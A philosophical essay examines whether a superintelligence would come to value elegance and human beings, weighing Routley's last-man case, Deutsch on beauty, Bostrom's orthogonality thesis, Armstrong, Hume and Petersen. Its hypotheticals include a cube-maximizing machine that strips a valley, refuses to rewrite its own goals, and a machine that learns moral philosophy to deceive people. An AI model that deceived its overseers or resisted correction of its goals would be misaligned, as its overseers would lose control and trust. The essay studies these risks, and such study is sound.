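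In Routley's second version, a whole last generation, unable to have children, clears the forests and empties the seas for respectable reasons, such as meeting their own needs or keeping everyone employed. Routley thought that they too behave badly, even though they don't act from spite, as the last man might seem to. If he is right, the value of what they destroy can outweigh its usefulness to the people still alive.

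Don Mannison, one of the first critics, agreed that the freedom principle permits what the last man does but was unconvinced that the act is wrong. He asked what anyone could say to a person who doesn't share Routley's reaction. A survey finding that most people share it would not show that it is right. Mannison held that a world without anyone to value things has no value.

That view can look true by definition, because people naturally say that nothing has value unless it has value *to* someone. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, object to such attempts to secure human privilege through definitions. They argue that people already understand words like "moral" and "value", and that ordinary usage doesn't restrict those words as the definitions require. The same objection applies to Abecassis's definition of objective value as whatever promotes complexity.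 Moore would also have objected, because he held that goodness is simple and can't be analysed in non-moral terms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains. Even if he was wrong about that, someone can understand that a characteristic promotes complexity and still sensibly ask whether it is good.

Robert Elliot offered a way to condemn the last man without supposing that value exists independently of minds. On his account, a thing has value if somebody values it at some time, even if that person and the thing never exist at the same time. If Routley wanted in 1978 for forests of mountain ash to be standing in 2078, the forests could have value in 2078 even if everyone was dead. Elliot can therefore acknowledge that the example has observers, namely the people now reading it. Routley disliked making value depend on such attitudes, and wrote that whether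 the blue whale survives should not depend on "what humans know or what they see on television."

Elliot's account might let humans count as valuable, since they value themselves, but it would not support Abecassis's premise 3. A superintelligence that discovered this value would have learned something about human attitudes. It might not come to share them, just as a person can learn that somebody once treasured a teacup without treasuring it too.

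The example is also weak evidence about the value of elegance, because the last man kills living things of every sort, elegant or not. Even if he kills the animals painlessly, he takes away the rest of their lives, and many people would condemn him for that alone. The philosopher Stanley Benn proposed a more relevant variant. He supposed that all humans were doomed to die next Christmas Day, and thought that anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works perished at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Those who do might regret the loss because they already care about art, as Benn's wording allows.

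### A planet on the far side of the galaxy

In *The penumbral plunge*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes a planet on the far side of the galaxy that nobody on Earth will ever see or affect, and asks what we hope it is like. He hopes that it has life rather than being a sterile rock, and preferably a great diversity of complex life, like a coral reef or a rainforest. He would also like it to have beings capable of art, science, love and war, and above all beings who ask questions that they may never be able to answer. He says that he takes the value of life as a starting point and won't argue for it. He wants to show that philosophy makes Earth a better place even if it never settles anything or improves anyone.

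This is the most favourable of the four examples to humans. Schwitzgebel prefers a planet of curious humans to one of ecstatic llamas, and he calls Earth perhaps the brightest spot of value in the galaxy. But he values humans for their wonder and inquiry, not for how economically they are put together. A rainforest is lavish rather than economical. He also doesn't regard the value of diversity as mainly aesthetic, because he thinks aesthetic value needs a spectator, at least an imagined one. If inquiry is what makes a planet worth hoping for, a superintelligence might supply more of it than humans do.

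In *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge* (2015), Schwitzgebel tests the method on iron. He imagines adding seas of it to a distant planet's core, or taking them away, and finds that he doesn't care as long as the inhabitants are unaffected. This control case suggests that people aren't simply hoping for more of everything. He would presumably care just as little about a huge flawless crystal buried in the same core, although hardly anything that size has a shorter description.

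He also admits that these exercises show only that he regards something as intrinsically valuable, and that other people might differ. Moore, Nozick and Routley face the same problem, because each relies on human reactions. Their evidence would be stronger if very different minds reacted in the same way.

### Bees, infants and flowers

Some very different animals seem to be drawn to the same things. Bees and humans both favour symmetrical patterns, and in some experiments bumblebees did so before they had ever visited a flower. Many mammals respond protectively to the features of infants, and people respond to the big eyes and round heads of puppies as well as babies. If creatures that differ so much share these preferences, perhaps they have all noticed something real, and a superintelligence would notice it too.

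The physicist David Deutsch developed an argument of this type in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and discussed objective beauty again in *Q&A* (Deutsch and Sainani 2015), an interview for the journal *Nature*. He starts from the problem that flowers had to attract insects. Two animals of the same species can use an arbitrary signal because they inherit matching equipment for sending and receiving it. Plants and insects had no such shared code, so a plant needed a signal that insects would recognise easily and that would be hard for other plants to fake. Deutsch conjectures that the easiest solution was to meet standards of beauty that are not specific to any species. This would explain why humans, who played no part in the original arrangement, also find flowers beautiful.

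Plants that don't need insects give Deutsch's argument some support. Grasses and oaks are pollinated by wind, and their flowers are mostly small and drab. But some flowers smell of rotting meat, which attracts flies, and most people find them revolting even though their signal crosses the same gap between species. Deutsch could fairly answer that these flowers imitate something flies already wanted, so no new signal had to evolve.

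A simpler explanation covers most of the same facts. A flower has to stand out from leaves, and insects have to remember it. Bold contrast, repetition and symmetry make almost any pattern easier to pick out and remember, and human eyes also have to find objects against a cluttered background. Humans and insects also inherited some of the same light-sensing chemistry from a distant common ancestor. The agreement is also less complete than it looks, because many flowers have ultraviolet markings that guide bees to the nectar but that people cannot see.

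Ants, bears and humans all like sugar because it supplies energy, so their agreement doesn't show that sweetness is valuable in itself. Cats can't taste sweetness because the gene for part of the necessary receptor stopped working in their meat-eating ancestors, and a cat that ignores syrup isn't making a mistake. The response to infants has a similar limit. Mammals have to feed their young, so a mother who was indifferent to them would leave few descendants, whereas a sea turtle buries her eggs on a beach and leaves. A superintelligence would have neither a mammal's ancestry nor its need to feed young.

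A superintelligence would also need to predict the world, so it would share the commenter's reason for using elegant equations. But this reason to like short theories would not also give it a reason to like humans.

This explanation means that the agreement adds no evidence that elegance is valuable, because creatures with the same needs would agree whether or not it was. Elegance could still be valuable, just as pain may be bad in itself even though many species avoid it for equally clear evolutionary reasons. Even if Deutsch is right, he has found only a standard that many minds share. Sidgwick could accept that standard and still deny that beauty has any value where no mind enjoys it.

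### Jokes and correct nests

*Orthogonality*, an online resource for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains how a property can be real without appealing to every mind. It contains a dialogue between two intelligent birds whose species evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. Thirteen stones are correct and nine are incorrect, because nine is three times three. One bird worries that correctness must be arbitrary if aliens don't care about it. The other answers that an alien with no interest in nests is guided by a different question, so it isn't disagreeing that thirteen is correct.

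She makes the same point about humour. Good jokes have some complicated property, and a listener's brain calculates whether a remark has it. The answer is a fact, and an alien could learn to calculate it. But the birds are also delighted by the result, which she calls "a further fact about us". Her companion protests that a rich, spacefaring species could take up humour and correct nests using almost none of its resources. She replies that it wouldn't be stingy to decline, because these things wouldn't be on its list of priorities at all.

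This account fits elegance even better than humour. Nobody has written down the property that makes jokes funny, but the description length of a string has an exact definition that doesn't involve human reactions. A machine could compare descriptions without taking any delight in them. The dialogue therefore shows that one can consistently grant that elegance is objective and expect an alien to be indifferent to it.

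The dialogue doesn't prove that value works the same way. Its readers already think that prime-numbered nests are silly and that humour varies, so they readily agree that an alien with no taste for such nests and no sense of humour has made no mistake. Many would not say the same of an alien who saw nothing bad in torture. "Funny" is also ambiguous. An alien could learn to predict what makes the birds laugh, but some philosophers would say that a funny joke is one that *deserves* laughter, and predicting laughter perfectly doesn't settle which jokes do. A defender of premise 3 could similarly say that elegance deserves to be cherished, but would then have to explain why. The dialogue does show that pointing to the elegance again is not an explanation.

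### What evolution explains about loving elegance

The commenter under *The Superwisdom Thesis*, who traced the human pursuit of happiness to evolution, reached a similar conclusion with a worse argument, that people value elegance because it somehow makes them happy. On this view, elegance is a means to happiness and, in evolutionary terms, to reproduction.

The argument confuses the cause of a goal with its content. Parents presumably evolved to love their children because loving parents left more descendants. But a mother caring for her sick son isn't trying to spread her genes, and she would still want him to recover if she came to believe he could never have children. His welfare is a final goal of hers, even though that goal has an evolutionary cause. A love of elegance could also have evolved, perhaps as a by-product of the ability to find patterns, and still be a love of elegance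 for its own sake.

The pleasure that people take in elegance doesn't make it a means to pleasure either. A mathematician may be delighted by a short proof because she already had the goal of finding one. Moore's *The Ideal* contains a test for such cases, in which a person enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company forever, although everything he sees is unreal. Moore thinks that this would be much worse than if the scenery and the people existed. Anyone who would refuse such a life wants something besides the pleasant experience, and the commenter's theory doesn't explain what that is.

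Another reader pressed the commenter, who then defined happiness more broadly, to include any drives that evolution built into humans. This makes the claim about happiness easier to defend but undermines the claim about elegance. If satisfying any evolved drive counts as happiness, saying that elegance makes people happy may mean only that they have a drive towards elegance, which they could be pursuing for its own sake.

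Some humans probably do have elegance as a final goal. Mathematicians keep looking for shorter proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. A new proof sometimes teaches them something, but many of them would enjoy it even if it didn't. This mildly supports Abecassis's argument, because a goal that can arise in one mind could arise in another, but it gives no reason to think that every intelligent mind would have that goal.

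### Goals without worth and worth without goals

Whether every mind has elegance as a final goal and whether elegance has intrinsic value are separate questions, so there are four possibilities.

| | Every mind has elegance as a final goal | Some minds do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Elegance has intrinsic value** | All minds pursue something that is worth pursuing | Some minds ignore something of real worth |
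| **Elegance has no intrinsic value** | All minds share a pointless taste | Some minds have the taste and others lack it |

Other people's suffering is no less bad if a man feels nothing about it, so indifference doesn't settle what a thing is worth. Nor does a thing become valuable because every mind pursues it. Suppose every mind in the universe descended from the birds in the dialogue and inherited their love of nests with a prime number of stones. They would all agree that a nest of thirteen stones is better than a nest of twelve, but adding the thirteenth stone would still do no good beyond pleasing them.

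A philosopher could close the gap by defining intrinsic value as whatever every mind would pursue if it reflected well enough. Abecassis might welcome this definition, but it would make premise 3 harder to establish. He could no longer support the premise by pointing to honeycombs or the unseen beauty of nature. He would have to show that all reflective minds end up loving elegance, which is the prediction the premise was supposed to support.

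## The case that intelligence and final goals are separate

In *The Superwisdom Thesis*, Abecassis expects every superintelligence to be moved by elegance because intelligence, as he defines it, includes telling better from worse. He is right that every capable mind needs that ability. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves each turn, so the next ten moves, five by each side, can be played in roughly 590 trillion ways. A program that examined all of them, at a hundred million a second, would need more than two months to choose one move. A practical program has to judge early which lines look promising and ignore the rest.

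But what counts as promising depends on the goal. In a variant called losing chess, players must capture whenever they can, and the first to lose all their pieces wins. A queen is a great asset in ordinary chess but often a burden in losing chess, because an opponent can force it to capture one piece after another. Experts at the two games would value the same queen very differently, and neither would be mistaken.

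Abecassis would reply with his argument that a mind able to detect efficiency in a honeycomb must also detect it in faces, algorithms and moral decisions, because separate machinery for each would waste resources. But the most economical design may be a single search procedure that works with any standard for what counts as a good result. A programmer could adapt a chess program to losing chess, in which players try to lose their pieces, by changing the rules and the test for who has won and keeping the same search procedure. Two minds could therefore have the same machinery for finding good options and still want different things.

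### Two machines with the same forecasts

Suppose two machines are each deciding what to do with a mountain valley that contains titanium ore. One's final goal is to make as many small titanium cubes as possible, and the other's is to make the valley as beautiful as possible. They use the same model of the world, which includes a way of scoring beauty from 0 to 100, so they make identical forecasts.

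| Plan | Cubes made (millions) | Beauty of the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Strip the whole valley | 900 | 5 |
| Mine one side only | 500 | 60 |
| Restore the valley and recycle scrap | 20 | 95 |

The cube machine strips the valley and the beauty machine restores it, though they agree on every number in the table. The cube machine predicts exactly how much beauty this will destroy, and teaching it more about beauty would not change its choice.

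Learning other facts might change the cube machine's plan. If a better survey showed that floods would stop the work early, so that stripping the valley would yield only 400 million cubes, the machine would mine one side instead. If visitors paid for the view, and each point of beauty brought in enough titanium for ten million more cubes, the three plans would yield 950, 1,100 and 970 million cubes, and the machine would again mine one side and protect the other. Beauty would be only an instrumental goal for it, though an observer might think it had come to love the scenery. If the visitors stopped coming, it would strip the rest of the valley.

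The table also suggests how a machine could solve Abecassis's bootstrap problem of telling improvements from damage. Suppose the cube machine considers rewriting itself to want beauty. It predicts that the new version would restore the valley and make 20 million cubes instead of 900 million, which is damage by its current standard. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, makes the same point with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would expect people to die as a result.

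This tendency has exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent might deliberately change its final goals, for instance to win the trust of partners who can inspect them, or because it already has a goal about what kind of agent to be. A machine with the goal of becoming compassionate might rewrite itself to be so, but the cube machine has no such goal.

The example shows that two minds can agree on the facts and choose differently without either being inconsistent, but it assumes that a goal is a separate part that a designer can replace. Many real minds, including human ones, aren't built that way.

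### The orthogonality thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom's thesis is more general than the example. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Moving along one axis leaves the position on the other unchanged. A superintelligence could in principle have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi forever.

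Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold complex goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence and isn't too complex to use. A goal would be too complex if, for example, the agent needed twenty years to check what the goal was.

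Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is only the claim that, if making paperclips is feasible, some possible agent has making them as its final goal. In the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted or inefficient, because the only difficulty it faces is that of making paperclips. The strong form matters more here because if indifference to elegance always made a mind less capable, minds that cared about elegance would tend to outperform the others. That would support part of Abecassis's argument.

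### Hume on belief and desire

Bostrom compares his thesis with the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume gives the example of a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone. The merchant uses arithmetic to find the total, but he cares about the total only because he wants to pay his debt. More generally, Hume thinks that we use reason to discover what causes what, and that this can't matter to someone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. He concludes that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

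Reason can still correct a desire that depends on a mistake. Someone who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. The cube machine likewise gave up its plan when it learned about the floods.

Hume also explains why people often feel that reason moves them. Some desires, such as kindness to children or a general liking for what is good, are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. A mathematician who says that reason alone led her to cherish a proof may have had a quiet love of proofs all along. If so, her experience is poor evidence that a mind without that love would come to cherish the proof.

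Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that action requires a desire, and that a desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it is enough to produce action. The second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire she already has.

Only the claim about changing desires threatens premise 4. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, some rationalists agree that nobody acts intentionally without a desire but think that a belief can create one. Someone who concludes that she is obliged to give $200 to Oxfam might come to want to give it, even if she had no earlier desire to do her duty. In the same way, a superintelligence that judged humans valuable might come to want them preserved.

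Sinhababu's theory doesn't rule this out. He defends it only as a truth about human psychology and says he doesn't think it holds for all possible agents. His evidence is also about people, such as how they feel when they act from a sense of obligation, so it only weakly supports claims about every mind. The theory helps Bostrom a little, because he needs only some minds of the kind it describes to be possible at each level of intelligence, and if Sinhababu is right, humans are such minds at the human level.

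### If beliefs can motivate by themselves

Bostrom describes several ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate on their own.

A stronger desire might override the belief. Suppose that judging the valley to be valuable made the cube machine as reluctant to destroy it as to lose 50 million cubes. The machine would still strip the valley, since mining only one side would mean 400 million fewer cubes. Anyone who replies this way accepts much of premise 4, however, because the machine would be moved by the valley's value and would spare it whenever that meant losing fewer than 50 million cubes.

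Alternatively, a mind might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs about value that would motivate it. This is plausible if there are no truths about value to discover. But if there are such truths and ordinary people can find them, it would be odd if a mind that is better than people at discovering almost everything else missed them.

Bostrom suggests that fully understanding a moral truth may take some special faculty, and that a mind could be superb at prediction and planning without it. He illustrates the gap between intelligence and full rationality with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony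 as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be intelligent either way. His indifference wouldn't stop him from predicting exactly how much a Tuesday operation would hurt, finding the best surgeon, and saving money by declining the anaesthetic.

The most speculative possibility is a system so alien that it has nothing resembling beliefs or desires. A theory about what beliefs can do would not apply to it. But a system that plans well must keep track of how things are, which is much of what a belief does, so a good planner with nothing like beliefs may be hard to build.

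These possibilities show that someone can reject Hume and still accept the orthogonality thesis, but not that the thesis is true. A moral realist could hold that a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to understand morality, and that this understanding would change what it wants. Bostrom has not refuted that view, though he has shown that it depends on substantial assumptions.

### What denying the thesis involves

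Armstrong argues that if the thesis were false, there would be some feasible goal, such as making cubes, that no highly intelligent agent could have. A designer with unlimited intelligence would fail to build an efficient machine with that goal, and so would a human society that spent a million years on the project with vast resources and every reason to succeed. No system of rewards could train such a machine, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. Even a whole society that wanted to pursue the goal could not do so effectively. Armstrong finds all this extraordinarily hard to believe.

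Armstrong himself says that the later items on the list follow from the claim that no efficient agent with the goal can exist, so they are not separate difficulties. If that claim were true, they would be unsurprising. A society could also spend a million years failing to build a perpetual motion machine, but physicists can explain that failure by the conservation of energy. Abecassis needs an equally clear account of what would stop the cube project. The paper at least forces opponents to give positive arguments instead of treating their view as the default, which is the measure of success given in the opening note of an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*.

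Armstrong has a more concrete argument about oracles, by which he means superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world. Suppose somebody connected an oracle to a machine of ordinary human intelligence whose goal was to produce as many cubes as possible. The machine could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that yielded the most cubes. Together, the two would behave like a superintelligence with that goal. So anyone who thinks no such superintelligence is possible must also think nobody could build the oracle.

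Abecassis might accept this and say that a mind wise enough to answer such questions would refuse to help with a pointless project. But even a superintelligence that loved beauty would have to forecast the results of plans it disliked in order to reject or prevent them, so it would need the cube column of the table as well as the beauty column. It is hard to see why being able to calculate those figures would stop a machine from acting on them.

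A more cautious objection is that cube-making minds are possible but unstable, and that they all drift towards the same goals as they improve themselves. Armstrong replies that builders who expected this drift would try hard to prevent it, and so would a machine that was improving itself. He adds that if it is difficult to build a mind with a chosen goal, accidents might be expected to produce many different goals rather than the same one. This makes universal convergence unlikely, though it would not rule out a strong tendency to converge.

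### Cubes for pay and cubes for their own sake

Armstrong notes that a person with a gun to his head may put all his ability into a stranger's goal. The gun changes what he works on but doesn't make him less intelligent. In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares use wages instead of a gun, imagining someone who has to sell titanium cubes to feed a family. This worker wouldn't quit out of boredom and could become very good at making cubes. The calculations the worker uses to figure out how to make more cubes could directly control the actions of another mind, which would then make cubes without being paid.

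A superintelligence could understand ethics without being motivated by it, just as an alien could identify good jokes without enjoying them. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably be much better than people at working out which action is morally best.

In an older version of the argument, published on Arbital, aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. Those who accepted would have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produced more. These questions would be no harder for an agent that made paperclips without being paid. The paid workers would also eat and do useful research because both help with making paperclips, and the unpaid agent could recognize this equally well.

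But when the person with a family asks why she is making cubes, she has an answer that satisfies her. The unpaid machine has none, and Abecassis thinks an intelligent mind would find such a goal arbitrary and drop it. If a machine could keep wanting cubes only by never thinking about why, it would have a blind spot that the paid worker lacks. Arbital acknowledges that the strong form of the thesis would then be false.

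But the worker also runs out of reasons, as the wine buyer did. If someone asks why she wants her children to do well, she may have nothing to add. This doesn't make her love unstable or her thinking defective. A defender of premise 4 has to explain why a machine whose final goal is to make cubes would give up that goal when asked the same question. He could say that children really are worth caring about and cubes are not. That may be true, but it helps his case only if the machine is motivated by what is worth caring about, and premise 4 was supposed to establish that.

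He could also say that the argument proves too much. There might seem to be a possible mind for anything, including one that believes that 2 + 2 = 5, yet nobody infers that arithmetic is a matter of taste. Arbital replies that false beliefs hinder a machine in a way that unusual goals don't. A machine that thought two pairs of cubes made five would keep running short of cubes, while one that ignored the beauty of the valley would have as many as it predicted. The reply works unless ignoring beauty makes a mind worse at predicting or planning.

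### What the thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely each goal is. Yudkowsky and Soares say any method of growing AI systems will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. Armstrong says that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to supply good goals. Some designs may also be unsuited to certain goals. Arbital describes a theoretical design that can pursue only goals about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and could not easily be given the goal of making large diamonds exist.

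*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people often start by claiming that hostile superintelligence is possible and end up concluding that it is likely, or even nearly certain. Its author blames some of Armstrong's wording and the word "orthogonal", which many readers take to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll, 14 of 16 people thought that the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the author worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible, so the polls don't show how common the mistake is. The mistake is serious because even if every kind of mind that Armstrong describes is possible, the superintelligences that people actually build might still mostly share a few goals.

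This limits what the commenter under Abecassis's essay could prove by citing the thesis. Abecassis says that superintelligence will necessarily become wise, and one possible counterexample would refute him. But the possibility of a cube machine would not refute the weaker claim that most of the superintelligences people could realistically build would be moved by elegance, and that claim would matter a great deal if true.

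The thesis could also be wrong in a way that doesn't help him. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that minds with arbitrary goals are logically possible but argues that competition would favour those that pursue intelligence itself, a goal that is neither human morality nor making paperclips. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's entry, thought readers were far too confident in the thesis. But he also thought that if some goals are incompatible with great intelligence, human values are more likely to be among them than making paperclips.

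### Whether a capable mind needs a sense of beauty

Mathematicians often use their sense of beauty to decide which problems to work on and which ideas to trust. If the best mathematics requires a love of elegance, a cube machine without that love would be a worse mathematician and probably worse at making cubes, so the strong form of the thesis would be false.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions this objection but directly answers only a similar one about curiosity, and says that the answer applies to most human drives. People investigate things partly because they enjoy finding out, but a machine could do so because it had estimated the value of the information, which is how much better it could expect its choices to turn out if it had the information.

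Suppose the cube machine thinks there is a 20% chance that a hill contains ore. Digging would use up the resources for 100 cubes and produce 300 if the ore is there. Digging without checking would lose 40 cubes on average (0.2 × 300 − 100), so the machine would leave the hill alone and gain nothing. With a reliable survey, it would dig only if there was ore, which gives it a 20% chance of gaining 200 cubes, or 40 on average. The machine should therefore be willing to give up as many as 40 cubes for the survey, whether or not it is curious about hills.

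This calculation requires a list of possible answers and the value of each, but a curious person might poke at discoloured ground for no reason and find buried treasure that nobody could have listed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine could notice that investigating oddities sometimes leads to useful discoveries, and learn which kinds are worth checking. It might always investigate strange squawking from the bathroom, but look at discoloured ground only when that took little effort. They think it could do this better than humans, whose curiosity evolved long before science. People found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, and students often find the mathematics of the real explanation dull. A machine that could estimate well what was worth investigating would not need to enjoy discovery, just as a driver doesn't need a pill that makes opening car doors delightful.

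This is persuasive as an account of what is possible, but it is less clear that training would produce such a machine. A commenter under *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* says that game-playing agents do badly at Minecraft if their designers reward them only for winning, and are much more likely to win if they are also rewarded for exploring and gathering resources. If so, a capable machine might end up exploring for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this but suggest that the machine might later replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. That seems inconsistent with their view that a cube maker would refuse to stop wanting cubes, since a machine that valued exploring for its own sake would have the same reason to keep its curiosity.

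The reply is harder to extend to mathematical taste, because nobody has written down the calculation that would replace it. To work out the value of proving a conjecture, a machine would need to know what people might someday do with the proof. Greek geometers studied the ellipse about 1,800 years before Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, and they couldn't have included that benefit in any estimate. A machine could instead follow a general policy, such as studying simple things first because they tend to turn up again, but some simple truths, like "7 + 5 = 12", lead to few new ideas. Mathematicians with good taste pick out ideas that are both simple and fruitful, and they can't fully explain how.

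However, a skill can serve a further goal even if nobody can state its rules. The chess program Stockfish, which plays better than any human, evaluates positions with a neural network that nobody could translate into a list of maxims. These evaluations help it win, and it doesn't need to value good positions for their own sake. A machine could perhaps learn mathematical taste in the same way.

Chess is an unusually favourable case, though, because games end quickly with a clear result, so a program can learn from millions of them. A mathematical idea may take decades to prove useful. A mind that enjoyed beautiful ideas for their own sake would keep working on them in the meantime, when one that cared only about results might give up. But a machine that knew such ideas often prove useful late could also be patient, even if it didn't enjoy them.

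A superintelligence will probably need some way of ranking ideas that works at least as well as a mathematician's taste. That supports premise 1, but nobody has shown that the ranking works only in a mind that loves the ideas it ranks highly. Even if such a love were necessary, it might not extend to people. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine with 200 strange final goals, including a desire for code that uses memory elegantly. Training instilled that desire because such code had once been useful. Abecassis would expect the machine to value elegance everywhere, but some human programmers care about elegance in their code and not in the rest of their lives.

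## The case that understanding changes what a mind wants

People often change their goals as they learn. A man who grew up shooting deer for fun may give it up when he finds out how long a wounded deer takes to die. He would probably say he had understood something, not that his tastes had changed. If understanding has this effect on every mind, a superintelligence might come to care about the worth of human beings, whatever its makers trained it to want. Even if a few possible minds were exceptions, premise 4 could still hold for nearly all the minds people might build.

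### Learning what is good

The most direct argument combines moral realism with the claim that moral knowledge motivates. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and that a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would work this out along with everything else. If that mind were also fully rational, the paper argues, it would stop making paperclips and start promoting pleasure.

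The essay gives several reasons to think that a superintelligence would discover moral truths. It would have to know calculus to take over the world, and it would surely know that there can't be a married bachelor. In the author's view, moral truths are also not facts about physical objects, so a mind that can discover truths of mathematics and logic should be able to discover moral ones too. People evolved to reproduce, but they ended up with a general ability to reason that they could apply to morality, and training might give a machine the same ability. Nobody expects a superintelligence to deny evolution, even though a genius who does is easy to imagine and a few exist. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker is therefore poor evidence that one would exist.

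The author also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it odd that the machine in the usual story masters human moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal. Aaronson grants that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. His point is a fair reply to anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis as a prediction.

The argument requires both that there are moral facts and that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. If there are moral facts but knowing them motivates nobody, the cube machine could know that stripping the valley is wrong, as a tax lawyer knows which deductions are illegal, and use this knowledge only to predict who will object. If moral judgements always motivate but there are no moral facts, the machine would be moved by whatever it sincerely judged good, but it would have no moral truth to guide its judgement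 and might judge that cubes are good.

Internalism also doesn't easily support this argument. If being motivated is part of sincerely judging something good, then skill at discovering facts doesn't guarantee that a mind will make moral judgements. The cube machine could instead believe only that "people call this wrong, for these reasons", which would give it all the same predictions without motivating it. If a moral judgement is instead an ordinary belief, like a belief about where the ore is, a superintelligence would very likely form it. But then the realist has to explain why this belief would motivate the machine when its belief about the ore does so only because it wants cubes.

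The author argues that it would be irrational to understand what is valuable and not be moved by it. The example is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If he were fully rational, the author says, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and a fully rational machine would likewise see that happiness is better than paperclips.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, retells the philosopher Sharon Street's version of this case, which helps to explain what is wrong with such a person. Street's character, Hortense, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. On Tuesday she will remember the whole plan and do her best to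 defeat it.

The cube machine, by contrast, wants cubes on Tuesdays as much as on any other day, and its later self will carry out its plans. If Hortense is irrational because her desires conflict, her case gives no reason to call the machine irrational. A realist could say that her real mistake is failing to respond to the badness of pain. The comparison would then hold, but only for readers who already believe that a rational mind must respond to what is good or bad.

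The author considers the objection that some very intelligent people don't care about others. He answers first that caring about others takes a difficult argument, also from Parfit, that the line between oneself and other people is arbitrary. People often fail to act on arguments they accept, but a fully rational machine would not. He also answers that every intelligent person cares about their *own* suffering. But a machine may have no suffering to care about. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It* that Stockfish wins at chess without being happy or sad. The author replies that a machine might try pleasure out of curiosity, just as people would want to try "shmeasure" if many aliens declared it good. But people would try it because they already want good experiences and hope that this will be one.

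The essay's stated credences are more modest than its argument. It gives moral realism about an 85% chance of being true, the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance, and AI an 8% chance of ending humanity. The argument works only if realism is true, so these figures imply about a 59% chance (50 divided by 85) that moral facts, if they exist, would change a superintelligence's goals. This assumes that nothing else counts against the orthogonality thesis.

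The author also gives a figure of 92.5% for realism, based on a wager. The author argues that if realism is false, nothing matters, so people may as well act as if it were true. The author gives this reasoning a 50% chance of being sound, and so adds half of the remaining 15% to the figure for realism. But even a sound wager would only give people a reason to act as if realism were true, and would not create any moral facts for a machine to discover.

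If there are such facts, they may also be hard to find. *Dialogue*, a discussion of whether goodness is a natural concept, includes the thesis that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered what it is to be good, and that people's moral views fail badly outside ordinary experience. A superintelligence might do better, but on this view nobody should be confident of recognising what it found.

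### Goals that a mind has to work out

Petersen's argument begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal exactly. Suppose a company tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The instruction doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy they would snap on first use. Most importantly, it doesn't settle whether a clip counts if it could never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more clips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that a machine with any but the simplest goal would have to learn what its goal is.

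Learning a final goal seems impossible. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips can learn an instrumental goal, such as mining ore, by checking whether it leads to more paperclips. But if the machine corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary rather than learned. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

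Petersen answers that people seem to reason about their basic goals anyway. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, readers think that he has changed his basic values and improved. Even if he always wanted happiness and only found a better route to it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists in is hardly different from choosing a new goal. Petersen thinks that people do this by looking for coherence, adjusting their aims and beliefs until they fit together and treating none of them as beyond revision. A machine that found its goal both required and prohibited very small paperclips would have to revise something. Coherence, he says, can guide this reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself.

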